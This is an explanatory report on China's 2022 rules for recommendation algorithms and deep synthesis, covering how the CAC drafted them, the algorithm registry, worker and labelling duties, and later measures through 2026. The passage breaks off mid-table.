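# China's AI rules of 2022: recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, research ethics and city industry laws

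## Background: who made the rules and why they began with online content

In 2022 China put into force its first detailed, binding national rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos, search results and products people see online. Later that year it issued rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using deep learning and similar methods to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes China as the first country to impose detailed, binding rules on such common uses of artificial intelligence. Also in 2022, the national leadership published guidance on research ethics, two large cities passed laws to promote their AI industries, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

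| Date in 2022 | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Recommendation Provisions take effect | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three ministries or agencies |
| 20 March | Ethics Opinions appear | General Offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council |
| 12 August | First public list from the algorithm registry appears | CAC |
| 1 October | Shanghai's AI industry law takes effect | Shanghai people's congress |
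| 7 October | Controls on chip exports to China appear | US Commerce Department |
| 1 November | Shenzhen's AI industry law takes effect | Shenzhen people's congress |
| 25 November | Deep Synthesis Provisions appear, to take effect on 10 January 2023 | CAC and two ministries |

### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The CAC, China's internet regulator, led the drafting of both national AI rules. It grew out of the Party's propaganda system. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces the agency to an office that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up in May 2011 to clean up websites and manage online news. In 2014 this office merged with the staff of a new Party group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi Jinping, and the State Council gave the merged office authority over online content. The Party turned the group into a central commission in 2018.

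Since then, the CAC has had both a state name, under which it issues rules and fines companies, and a Party name, under which it is the office of that commission and comes directly under the Central Committee. Zhuang Rongwen, its director in 2022, was also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, told Kuo for *In a League of Its Own* (2023) that running the commission's secretariat gives the CAC a direct line to the top leadership. The CAC's staff inform the commission and carry out its decisions.

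The Cybersecurity Law of 2016, and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, extended the agency's reach beyond content. The agency's central office mostly writes rules and leaves enforcement to local branches, which vary considerably in competence. Creemers counts those in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong among the strongest. The central office handles the biggest cases itself. In July 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi about 8 billion yuan (1.2 billion US dollars) and withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

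That secrecy was fairly typical of the CAC. As of August 2022, DigiChina found, the agency did not publish its internal structure, its budget or the yearly disclosure report that ordinary agencies must produce. It was also unclear whether a company could sue it. A Harbin court held in 2019 that the city's CAC office was not an administrative body that could be sued, but the Shanghai office appears to have accepted being a defendant in a 2020 case. The agency has since become more open about its legal work. According to Lingua Sinica's *Laying Down the Law* (2025), it published its first comprehensive annual report on internet law in 2025, a 278-page document that includes plans for AI governance.

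### What the different documents can do

The Chinese documents of 2022 differ in legal weight. The Recommendation Provisions and the Deep Synthesis Provisions are departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue and companies must obey. These rules rank below laws passed by the national legislature and regulations issued by the State Council. The Recommendation Provisions therefore begin by listing the higher-ranking texts they are based on, as shown in the English version in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). For many violations, the CAC's own penalties apply only if no law or State Council regulation already provides one.

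The CAC may lack the authority to issue departmental rules because it is a Party body. In the Personal Information Protection Law, the legislature wrote "CAC provisions" where it would normally have written "departmental rules", and DigiChina suggests that the agency's rules may belong to another category. This probably matters little for the two AI rules, since the heads of ordinary State Council ministries also signed them.

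"Opinions" from the Party and the State Council, such as the Ethics Opinions, set out policy and direct officials to carry it out, often by writing binding rules later. A regulator cannot fine a company for breaching an opinion, but an official who ignores one has to answer to superiors. The Shanghai and Shenzhen laws are local regulations, which city people's congresses pass. They bind people and companies within the city and must give way to national law.

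### Toutiao and the missing editor

Recommendation algorithms were an odd place for AI rules to begin. They had featured little in the international debate about governing AI, and the Recommendation Provisions do not contain the term "artificial intelligence". The CAC began regulating these algorithms because of its original job of policing online content, and above all because of one news app.

ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012. The app used an algorithm to assemble a separate stream of stories for each reader, and by 2016 Toutiao was the most popular news app in China. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform that matched people with whatever interested them, vulgar or high-minded, and that it should not teach its users values. He also said that it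 was not a media company and did not need an editor-in-chief.

The timing was bad because Xi had demanded earlier in 2016 that official media serve the Party. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Party's flagship newspaper, printed an editorial that rebutted Zhang without mentioning his app. The newspaper argued that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief all the more. Criticism built up through 2017, and from 18 to 20 September the newspaper's website ran an attack a day. The first article blamed algorithms for the spread of vulgar content now that human editors no longer chose the stories. The second accused personalised feeds of trapping readers in an "information cocoon". The last covered copyright and the harm to creators, and ended by calling for better regulation.

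In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers over vulgar content and over running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its social news channel with a "New Era" channel of stories in line with the Party's message, which became the default feed. ByteDance also tried being more open, and in January 2018 its senior algorithm architect explained at a public event how the app worked. State television still accused Toutiao in March of showing users illegal medical advertisements, and in April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi. Zhang publicly apologised and promised to bring his algorithms closer to national values.

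Some of the complaints were justified. Deceptive medical advertising was a danger in China: in 2016 a student died after a treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. An employee of a different news app told Sheehan that whenever monthly users dipped, staff put more sexual content into the feeds. But Sheehan argues that the conflict was mainly about who decides which stories become prominent. With newspapers, and later with websites, the Party could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story. Toutiao had handed that decision to an algorithm that followed each reader's interests, so the public no longer saw the single account of events that the Party wanted. This reading fits the rules that followed, in which the CAC repeatedly told platforms to have staff manually intervene in what the algorithm promotes.

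### From content rules to a mandate

A download ban disciplines only one company, but at the end of 2019 the CAC issued two general rules, while it was still learning about the technology. It issued the November rule, on online audio and video, jointly with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator, about two months after a public outcry over a face-swapping app. The rule banned the use of deep learning to create or spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on falsified audio and video. In the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), a question-and-answer text for journalists, an official warned that deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made fakes of people's faces or voices, could endanger political and national security. Sheehan considers the rule hasty and its scope and labelling duties vague.

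The December rule was broader. It sorted online content into material the state encourages, "harmful" material that platforms should resist, and illegal material they must not carry. Harmful material included misleading headlines and gossip about scandals. Article 12 required platforms with personalised feeds to build recommendation models that conformed to this scheme and to provide for manual intervention and user choice.

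Sheehan reads this rule as a requirement to promote approved content. The Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), is a little softer. Article 11 only "encourages" platforms to show such content on front pages, in trending searches and in pop-up windows, although it forbids harmful content in the same places. Article 12 blurs the line between encouraging and requiring, because it requires recommendation models to conform to Article 11. The Recommendation Provisions, two years later, made promoting such content a duty by using the word "shall". The 2019 rule also left users' right to choose undefined, and a separate regulation was needed to fill that gap.

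Covid-19 slowed this work in the first half of 2020. On 7 December 2020, the Central Committee published a five-year programme for law-making and legal reform, which appears in English as DigiChina's *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society (2020-2025)* (2020). In point 22, a long list of tasks in internet law, the Committee called for standards and management rules on "algorithmic recommendations, deep fakes and other such new technology applications", alongside rules for livestreaming and question-and-answer sites. This brief mention gave the CAC a mandate from the top of the Party. When the Recommendation Provisions came out, the agency cited the outline as a reason for them in answers to journalists that Qilu Evening News (2022) printed.

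### How the CAC drafted the rules

The CAC knows online content well but has less in-house expertise in the technical and legal details of AI, so in early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of companies, universities and government institutions, to set up a committee on AI and online content. A think tank under the industry ministry led the work. The committee drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect user data and respect users' choices, and wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems. By 2020 the alliance was certifying news recommendation systems as "trustworthy". A certificate did not give a company full legal protection, but it gave some idea of where regulation was heading.

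Formal drafting, as Sheehan reconstructs it, went through these steps:

1. One bureau of the CAC takes charge. For both AI rules this appears to have been the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law, an inference from the office that received comments on the drafts.
2. The bureau consults scholars, think tanks and companies, sometimes more than a hundred experts for a single regulation. Some only comment. Others draft passages.
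3. The text goes to the other bureaus of the CAC and then to other ministries.
4. The CAC publishes a draft for comment. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) gives the dates for the recommendation rules: the CAC, acting alone, released the draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September.
5. The bureau revises the text and sends it round the ministries again.
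6. The ministries with a stake in the subject consent and co-sign.

The CAC's leaders adopted the Recommendation Provisions on 16 November 2021. The ministers for industry and public security and the head of the State Administration for Market Regulation, the antitrust authority, signed the final order, which is dated 31 December. The deep synthesis rules took longer. The CAC published a draft on 28 January 2022, adopted the final text on 3 November and issued it on 25 November. The industry and public security ministries co-signed it.

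Agencies that co-sign a rule help enforce it, and their involvement can change the text. The final Recommendation Provisions contain an article, absent from the draft, against using algorithms for monopolistic conduct or unfair competition. Sheehan attributes it to the antitrust authority, which was running a campaign against large internet platforms at the time. The drafters also added a duty to set up ethics review. CSIS's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a translation of a commentary that the CAC published in March 2022, presents this duty as a way to make companies take ethics seriously. But the final version dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", as DigiChina points out.

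### Who shaped the content

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, argues that Xi and Party ideology set the direction and limits of China's AI rules, but that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers did most to shape the rules within them. Many foreign observers assume instead that Xi makes every policy decision that matters in China. State media often portray Xi as directing the work in other fields, but they did not do so for the AI rules. The texts also lack the uncompromising tone that Sheehan associates with Xi's personal interventions.

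Sheehan starts from the finished rules and traces their terms and requirements backwards. "Algorithmic recommendation" appeared in a few business and technology articles in state media from 2014 to 2016, then in a growing number of critical articles from late 2016, many of them about Toutiao. People who advised the drafters also told Sheehan that the protections for workers in the Recommendation Provisions went back to a 2020 magazine exposé about food-delivery riders and the anger that followed it. This is his best evidence for outside influence, because people who took part in the process connected a particular article with a particular clause.

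The evidence is weaker on other points. Counting newspaper articles can show when officials became interested in a subject, but not who put a phrase into a draft. Tencent promoted the term "deep synthesis" before the CAC adopted it, and Sheehan acknowledges that how the term got into the drafting remains a mystery. Advisers see only the part of the process they took part in, and they may overrate its importance. The absence of Xi from the newspaper articles also doesn't rule out private instructions from him, since the CAC and its parent commission disclose so little.

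The December 2020 outline can be read in two ways. On paper, the Central Committee gave an order and the CAC obeyed. Sheehan instead sees the outline as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the responsible regulator for both subjects and had got them onto the Committee's list. Creemers's description of the secretariat makes Sheehan's reading plausible, since the same officials brief the leadership and carry out its decisions. But no public record shows who proposed the wording. The case for outside influence is much stronger for additions such as worker protection than for the content controls at the centre of both rules, because those controls addressed a concern the Party had held since long before there were algorithms to regulate.

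## The recommendation rules and the algorithm registry

The Recommendation Provisions bind companies that use "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide online information services in mainland China. Article 2 names five types of algorithm:

- generative or synthetic algorithms, which produce content such as text or images
- personalised recommendation, as in Toutiao's news feed
- ranking and selection, as in a list of trending topics
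- search filtering
- dispatching and decision-making, as when a delivery app assigns an order to a rider

The article also covers "other such" technologies, so the list is open-ended. This breadth helps explain how rules that began with a dispute over a news app came to deal with wages and prices. The table lists the main duties from DigiChina's translation of the final text. The Provisions set their own fine for some breaches and refer officials to other laws and rules for others.

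| Subject | Article | Duty of the provider | Own fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 6, 11 | Spread "positive energy"; provide for manual intervention; show content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, in trending searches and in pop-up windows | No |
| Manipulation | 14 | No fake accounts, likes or reshares; no rigging of rankings to sway public opinion or avoid supervision | Yes |
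| Notice | 16 | Tell users that an algorithm is at work and publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | Yes |
| User choice | 17 | Offer an off switch or an option that ignores personal characteristics; let users delete tags; explain decisions with a major effect on users | Yes |
| Workers | 20 | Protect pay and rest; improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, hours and rewards | No |
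| Pricing | 21 | No unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on a customer's habits or preferences | No |
| Competition | 15 | No unreasonable restrictions on other online services; no monopolistic or unfair conduct | No |

In effect, Articles 11 and 14 let a platform adjust its trending list in the state's interest but not in its own. Article 11 requires platforms to have staff who can step in to promote approved content, while Article 14 bars them from manipulating trending lists to influence public opinion.

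The user rights leave platforms some discretion. A company can keep recommending content after a user opts out of personalisation, as long as it stops using that person's characteristics. Users can delete the tags that drive their recommendations, which are labels such as "big spender" that a platform attaches to people to predict what they will want. The right to an explanation applies only when an algorithm has a "major influence" on a user's rights and interests. The Provisions do not define that threshold or specify how detailed an explanation must be.

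### What changed after the draft

The draft of August 2021, also in DigiChina's translation, was stricter on several points. It banned discriminatory user tags, but the final text bars only tags built from illegal or harmful keywords, so the Provisions do not directly forbid a platform from sorting people by, say, ethnicity or sex. Users also lost the right to correct their tags, though they can still delete them. Under the draft, they could demand an explanation and a remedy when an algorithm seriously affected them. The final text requires an explanation and leaves liability to other laws. It also encourages platforms to make ranking rules more transparent, which the draft had required. Several of these changes spared platforms work. The CAC consulted companies, among others, but that doesn't show who asked for the changes.

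Other changes made the rules stricter. The drafters added protections for elderly users, a licence requirement for algorithmic news services and a ban on generating fake news. They also raised the fines and extended them to breaches of the off-switch duty, which the draft had left other laws to punish. The draft already barred platforms from favouring their own products in rankings, and the final Article 15 covers unfair conduct towards other companies more broadly.

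### Delivery riders and Article 20

The duty to workers stands out in a rule written mainly by a content regulator. Sheehan traces it to "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a September 2020 exposé in the magazine *Renwu*. China then had about 6 million delivery riders, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set delivery times and calculated pay. As the companies competed, they shortened delivery times and cut pay, and riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to keep up. The article described riders dying on the road and drew on years of survey work by Chinese sociologists.

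It spread quickly and caused public outrage. Ele.me responded by letting customers agree to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time. Many commentators objected that this only shifted the burden to customers. In July 2021 seven agencies, including the CAC, told platforms to base delivery times on a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. Article 17 of the CAC's August draft already covered workers, and the final version, Article 20, explicitly added their rights to pay and rest.

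The state's sympathy did not extend to riders who organised. Police often detained strike leaders, and they arrested a prominent organiser in early 2021.

### Fines

For breaches marked "yes" in the table, officials first issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, about 1,500 to 15,000 US dollars. The draft set a range of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan. Even the higher maximum is small for a large platform. The CAC fined DiDi about 80,000 times as much in 2022 under national laws. A news feed could lose far more money from suspended updates than from the fine.

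The maximum fine is low because the Provisions are departmental rules, and the State Council caps the fines that such rules can set. The general cap was 30,000 yuan when the CAC published the draft in August 2021, and the draft set its maximum fine at that amount. A State Council notice raised the cap to 100,000 yuan in November, and the final text, issued in December, raised the maximum fine to match.

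The Provisions set no fine for breaches of the duties on worker protection, pricing, competition and approved content. Regulators have to find a penalty in another law, regulation or departmental rule. That penalty may well be heavier, but enforcing Article 20, the worker protection duty, depends on labour rules that did not fully cover delivery riders.

### How a filing works

The Provisions also created the algorithm registry, which opened on the day they took effect, 1 March 2022. A filing goes through these steps:

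1. The provider decides whether its service has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capability". Only such services must file, and they also need a security assessment.
2. Within 10 working days of starting the service, it submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.
3. The national or provincial CAC office has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are not, it must refuse and give reasons.
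4. The provider displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.
5. It reports any change within 10 working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

Formally, the filing is a record rather than a licence, because the service is already running when the provider files and the office checks only that the documents are complete. A company that files false information can lose its filing and, in serious cases, face a fine within the same range.

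Chinese authorities have long kept registers of this kind, including for construction projects and books, and the CAC opened one for blockchain services in 2019. The earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found was in 2016, when the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed one after the student's death linked to a Baidu advertisement. During the drafting, an expert also pointed the CAC to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies, which gives citizens information about their government. China's registry differs in that it mainly gives the government information about companies.

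The Provisions do not define the test in step 1, and companies were unsure whether it applied to them. The first public list, released in August 2022, covered 30 algorithms from 24 companies. The law firm Linklaters had expected mostly news and other content services, but the list also included algorithms that recommended jobs, arranged food deliveries and turned speech into text. Linklaters suggested that companies were eager to appear compliant, or that provincial offices read the test broadly.

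### What a public entry leaves out

The published descriptions are short. Weibo, a social media platform similar to Twitter, filed the algorithm behind its "hot search" list of trending topics. According to Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, the entry describes a sum of three popularity scores, for searches, discussion and dissemination, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient":

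score = (search + discussion + dissemination) × interaction coefficient

Invented numbers for two topics show how the formula works:

| Topic | Search | Discussion | Dissemination | Sum | Coefficient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1,300 |
| Film star | 700 | 500 | 300 | 1,500 | 0.8 | 1,200 |

The flood ranks higher although people searched for, discussed and shared the film star more. With a coefficient of 1 for both topics, the film star would lead by 1,500 to 1,000. The order therefore depends on how Weibo calculates the coefficient, which the formula does not show. It also does not show how Weibo measures each kind of popularity, over what period, or whether it discounts fake accounts. It has no term for manual intervention, although Article 11 requires platforms to provide for it. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about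 this algorithm could almost have guessed the description.

They also found that companies give the CAC much more than it publishes. The registry's website has a user manual with screenshots of the filing forms. Providers must list every open-source and self-built data set they used for training, with its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Providers also upload a security self-assessment, and the public sees none of this information. The manual does not show what a self-assessment must contain, and it gives only the titles of two further sections, on strategy and on risk prevention.

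When the first list came out, Bloomberg's *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022) left open whether companies had shown regulators their code in private. Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that the registry gives officials access to code. A filing therefore gives regulators a list of what goes into an algorithm and the company's own account of the risks, but they cannot use it to test how the algorithm behaves.

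The CAC also probably could not make full use of the information. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that CAC officials at one meeting understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms with metaphors and simplified language. One meeting is weak evidence about a whole agency, and the CAC can call on outside experts. Sheehan and Du still see some use in the registry, because officials can learn from it what they do not know and use it as a basis to demand more information.

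### From filing to approval

For generative AI, officials soon began to treat filing much like licensing. Measures issued in 2023 required providers to meet the existing filing duties and did not change the procedure. In practice, as Sheehan describes, officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. At first, companies and regulators handled this through informal exchanges. In October 2023 a standards body published draft tests for models to pass before filing. Objectionable content had to make up less than 4 percent of each training data set, and more than 90 percent of answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable.

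Under the 2022 rule, a company could launch and then file within 10 working days. But according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, public-facing AI models have had to go through filing before launch since 2023, and the process usually takes two to five months. A company waiting for acceptance has a strong reason to make whatever changes officials want, even if the possible fine is small.

### How large the registry has become

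The system now has several lists with different scopes. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis by the research firm Trivium China, counts two of them separately. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives later official figures for generative AI.

| List | Entries | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 30, first list only | August 2022 | Linklaters |
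| Deep synthesis algorithms | 3,234 | April 2025 | Trivium China |
| Generative AI services | 748, plus 435 applications | End of 2025 | MLex |

The 435 applications are products that use a model already on file, and local offices register them separately. Qian worked with more than 6,000 deep synthesis and generative AI records, updated to November 2025. Neither she nor Trivium China counted the recommendation list, and its present size can't be inferred from its first 30 entries.

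These figures are a poor measure of technical progress. A model usually appears once, under its family name, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and later versions are not listed separately. Military systems and models that companies use only internally do not appear. By April 2025 Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three, mainly because Alibaba has more subsidiaries and apps.

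Subsidies also distort the count. Qian found dozens of cities that pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. A single filing can therefore earn a company 50 times the maximum fine under the Recommendation Provisions, and some companies may file mainly to collect the money.

### Did platforms comply?

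In a Chinese commentary from early 2022, available in English as CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, an IT professional reported that the main internet companies had already added an off switch. But he had to search for some time to find it in several large apps, and he doubted that this met the duty to inform users clearly. He proposed that platforms should need a user's permission before personalising anything. This was one person's test, so it doesn't show how many people found or used the switch.

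An engineering manager at a delivery platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the algorithm for riders had become a top priority. Meituan stated in its registry entry that it calculated four delivery times for each order and used the longest. Both accounts come from the companies, and Sheehan notes anecdotal evidence that riders' work remained exhausting and insecure.

Regulators' actions in 2026 are better evidence. In January the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of banned algorithm practices for food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, travel and ticketing platforms. By May, TechNode reported, 14 platforms had made 63 changes and 139 commitments. Qunar, a travel site, set up a task force on problems including price discrimination against repeat customers. Meituan announced 13 measures, including changes to how it assigns orders and handles late deliveries.

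Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) lists a promise not to charge people different prices for the same product, under the same conditions, because of their browsing history or past spending. Article 21 had banned unreasonable price differences of this kind since March 2022. The promise suggests that four years of the Provisions had not settled the matter, though it doesn't prove that every platform had broken the rule, because the negative list is more precise than the word "unreasonable". The CAC acknowledged that some platforms corrected problems selectively or waited for competitors to move first. It also reported that platforms had largely ended fines for late deliveries, which would be a gain for riders if it lasts.

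The worker protections are also getting a stronger legal basis. In April the Party and State Council issued guidelines that call for regular audits of platform algorithms and consultation with workers. On 8 October the labour ministry published a draft departmental rule for riders, drivers, livestreamers and others. Xinhua's *China proposes new labor protections for gig workers* (2026) puts their number at about 84 million. The draft would protect workers whom a platform manages but who do not fully qualify as its employees. The lack of protection for these workers had weakened Article 20.

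The draft would make the 2021 guidance's "moderate algorithm" a binding principle. Platforms would have to explain to workers how the algorithms that affect them operate, and could not use markedly abnormal data as a general performance standard. Except in major emergencies, a person would have to review any decision to stop giving a worker orders or to ban an account. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language explainer, a person would also have to answer complaints about pay, hours, ratings or bans within 48 hours.

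Riders still face this problem. *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026), from the business magazine *Caijing*, describes a rider in Henan who reached a shop and found that it was not taking delivery orders. He cancelled, and the platform fined him 50 yuan. It then rejected his appeal because his evidence did not show the shop's details. Under the draft, a person would answer his appeal but might still reject it. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that some scholars want the final rule to spell out when a worker may refuse an order and how platforms must correct wrong distances. Analysts in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) expect financial pressures and enforcement difficulties to limit the rule's effect.

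## The deep synthesis rules

The Deep Synthesis Provisions deal with software that makes or alters content, while the Recommendation Provisions deal with how software selects it. The deep synthesis rules grew out of public anger over face-swapping, but the CAC's final version also covered chatbots, music generators and virtual worlds.

### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

In February 2019, an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another star, Yang Mi. The clip went viral, and people argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the right to control one's own likeness. He deleted it within two days and apologised. In April, as Sheehan recounts, a subcommittee of the national legislature proposed adding to the civil code a ban on using information technology to fake a person's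 likeness. It explained that "some ministries" had asked for action on face-swapping.

In August 2019 the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The resulting criticism over privacy and misinformation probably prompted the CAC's hurried rule on audio and video that November.

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat as well as film, streaming and games businesses, had reason to fear strict rules on AI-generated media. In May 2020 its think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report that called it "amateur and unscientific" to use "deepfake" for all such content. The report proposed the term "deep synthesis" instead and described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. It acknowledged the risks of fraud and election interference but urged governments not to rush into regulation.

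The CAC adopted the term, though the report may have partly backfired. Officials had been concerned mainly with face swaps, but their rule also covers the other technologies Tencent had described, such as text generation and image enhancement. Sheehan notes that officials may have planned a broad rule anyway.

### Who has to do what

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the final text in English as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Article 23's definition of deep synthesis names both deep learning and virtual reality. Its examples include question-and-answer dialogue, voice conversion, music generation, face-swapping, image repair and 3D reconstruction.

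The article also defines three roles. A provider offers the service, a technical supporter supplies technology to the provider, and a user uses the service to make or spread content. Each can be an organisation or an individual.

Suppose that Li uploads a photo of her colleague Chen to an app, which puts Chen's face on an actor in a film clip. The app company rents its face-swapping model from another firm. The app company is the provider, the model firm is the technical supporter and Li is the user. The main duties divide as follows:

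| Duty | Article | App company | Model firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify Li's identity, for example by phone number, before letting her publish | 9 | Yes | No |
| Screen the photo and the finished video, by software or by hand | 10 | Yes | No |
| Prompt Li to inform Chen and get his separate consent | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Assess the security of the face-swapping tool | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Add a mark that does not disturb use, and keep logs | 16 | Yes | No |
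| Add a conspicuous label if the video could mislead the public | 17 | Yes | No |
| File with the CAC | 19 | If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people | Yes |

Chen's protection depends largely on Li, because Article 14 requires the companies to prompt her to get his consent but not to check that she did. The model firm may never deal with Li directly, so in practice its prompt would probably have to appear in the app.

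App stores must check the app's security assessment and filing, and refuse, suspend or remove the app if it breaks the rules (Article 13). Article 18 forbids anyone, including Li, from using technical means to delete, alter or hide the mark or the label.

The filing duty for technical supporters extended the algorithm registry to companies that sell only to other businesses. The law firm Zhong Lun's *CAC Issues Landmark Rule to Rein in Deepfake Misuse* predicted that clients might start demanding a filing from any supplier bidding for their work.

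### The January draft and the final text

*Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (Creemers, 2022) is a translation of the draft that the CAC released in January 2022. The agency changed the draft substantially over the next ten months.

| Subject | Draft | Final text | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology suppliers | Count as providers, with all their duties (Art. 2) | Separate role with fewer duties (Art. 23) | Lighter |
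| Filing | Every provider (Art. 19) | Providers that meet the public opinion test, and technical supporters (Art. 19) | Lighter |
| Visible labels | Position set for each medium (Art. 14) | A "reasonable position", where content could mislead (Art. 17) | Lighter |
| Unobtrusive marks | Provider must be able to recognise and trace its content (Art. 13) | Mark and logs only (Art. 16) | Lighter |
| Unlabelled content | Stop its spread until someone labels it (Art. 15) | No such duty | Lighter |
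| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if no higher law sets a penalty (Art. 22) | Only penalties in other laws and regulations (Art. 22) | Lighter for some breaches |
| News | General ban on illegal "false information" (Art. 6) | Specific ban on fake news, and limits on reprinting (Art. 6) | Heavier |
| Removing labels | No rule | Banned for everyone (Art. 18) | Heavier |
| Illegal or harmful content | Deal with it and with the user (Art. 10) | Also keep records and report it to officials (Art. 10) | Heavier |
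| Security assessment | Tools that edit faces, voices or sensitive scenes (Art. 11) | Also tools that generate them (Art. 15) | Heavier |
| Consent prompt | For "significant" editing of faces or voices (Art. 12) | For any such editing (Art. 14) | Heavier |

The model firm in the example gained most from these changes. The draft would have required the firm to verify Li's identity and screen her photo, even if it never dealt with her.

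The cut in penalties is harder to judge. As with the worker protection duty in the Recommendation Provisions, an official who wants to punish a missing label has to look elsewhere for a penalty and may not find one that fits. Officials can order a service with serious security risks to stop registering users or updating information (Article 21).

The drafters also expanded the political duties. The draft did not mention the country's image, but the final text forbids using deep synthesis for illegal activities that "harm the image of the nation" and requires a security assessment for tools that could affect that image. Neither provision defines the phrase.

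### ChatGPT and the measures of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the CAC issued the Provisions, which already covered services of this kind in China. Article 23 lists "question-and-answer dialogues" among its examples, and Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on "smart dialogue" that imitates a person and could mislead the public. Both items were in the January draft. From 10 January 2023, companies offering similar chatbots in China also had to screen users' questions and the chatbots' answers.

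Yet the CAC soon drafted separate measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Sheehan describes this as a habit of Chinese technology regulators, who issue a rule quickly, see where it falls short and then add another. They had regulated deepfakes the same way, first with the 2019 rule and then with the Provisions.

The Provisions seem to have lacked some rules that chatbots needed. A face-swap app alters material that a user supplies, whereas a chatbot composes answers from patterns in its training data. Article 14 requires companies to keep training data secure and to protect personal information in it, but sets no standard for its quality or political content. The Provisions also do not require a chatbot's answers to be accurate. The draft filing tests of October 2023 addressed the gap on training data.

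The 2023 measures did not replace the Provisions. The 2025 labelling measures cite both as their legal basis and use Article 17 of the Provisions to define which services need a visible label.

### What the labelling measures of 2025 added

By then, cloned voices and fake images were common online. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, describes three cases. During the National Day holiday in 2024, videos using a clone of the voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. In January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble circulated after an earthquake in Tibet. In March, police detained a man for eight days because he had used an AI app to write and spread a rumour about a celebrity's gambling losses.

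The labelling measures, which the CAC and three other agencies issued that month, took effect on 1 September 2025. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in a file's data.

A mandatory national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, requires the text of a label on an image or video to be at least 5 percent as high as the picture's shortest side. On a video 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, that is 54 pixels. A video's label must appear at the start and last at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The hidden label is metadata (descriptive information stored in the file) with the name or code of the service that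 made the content and a unique number for the item.

These measures brought back two ideas that the CAC had dropped from the 2022 draft: label positions for each medium, and a way to trace content to the service that made it. They also gave platforms a part in labelling. When Li posts her video, the platform has to check the file, and what it must tell viewers depends on what it finds:

| What the platform finds | Notice beside the video |
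|---|---|
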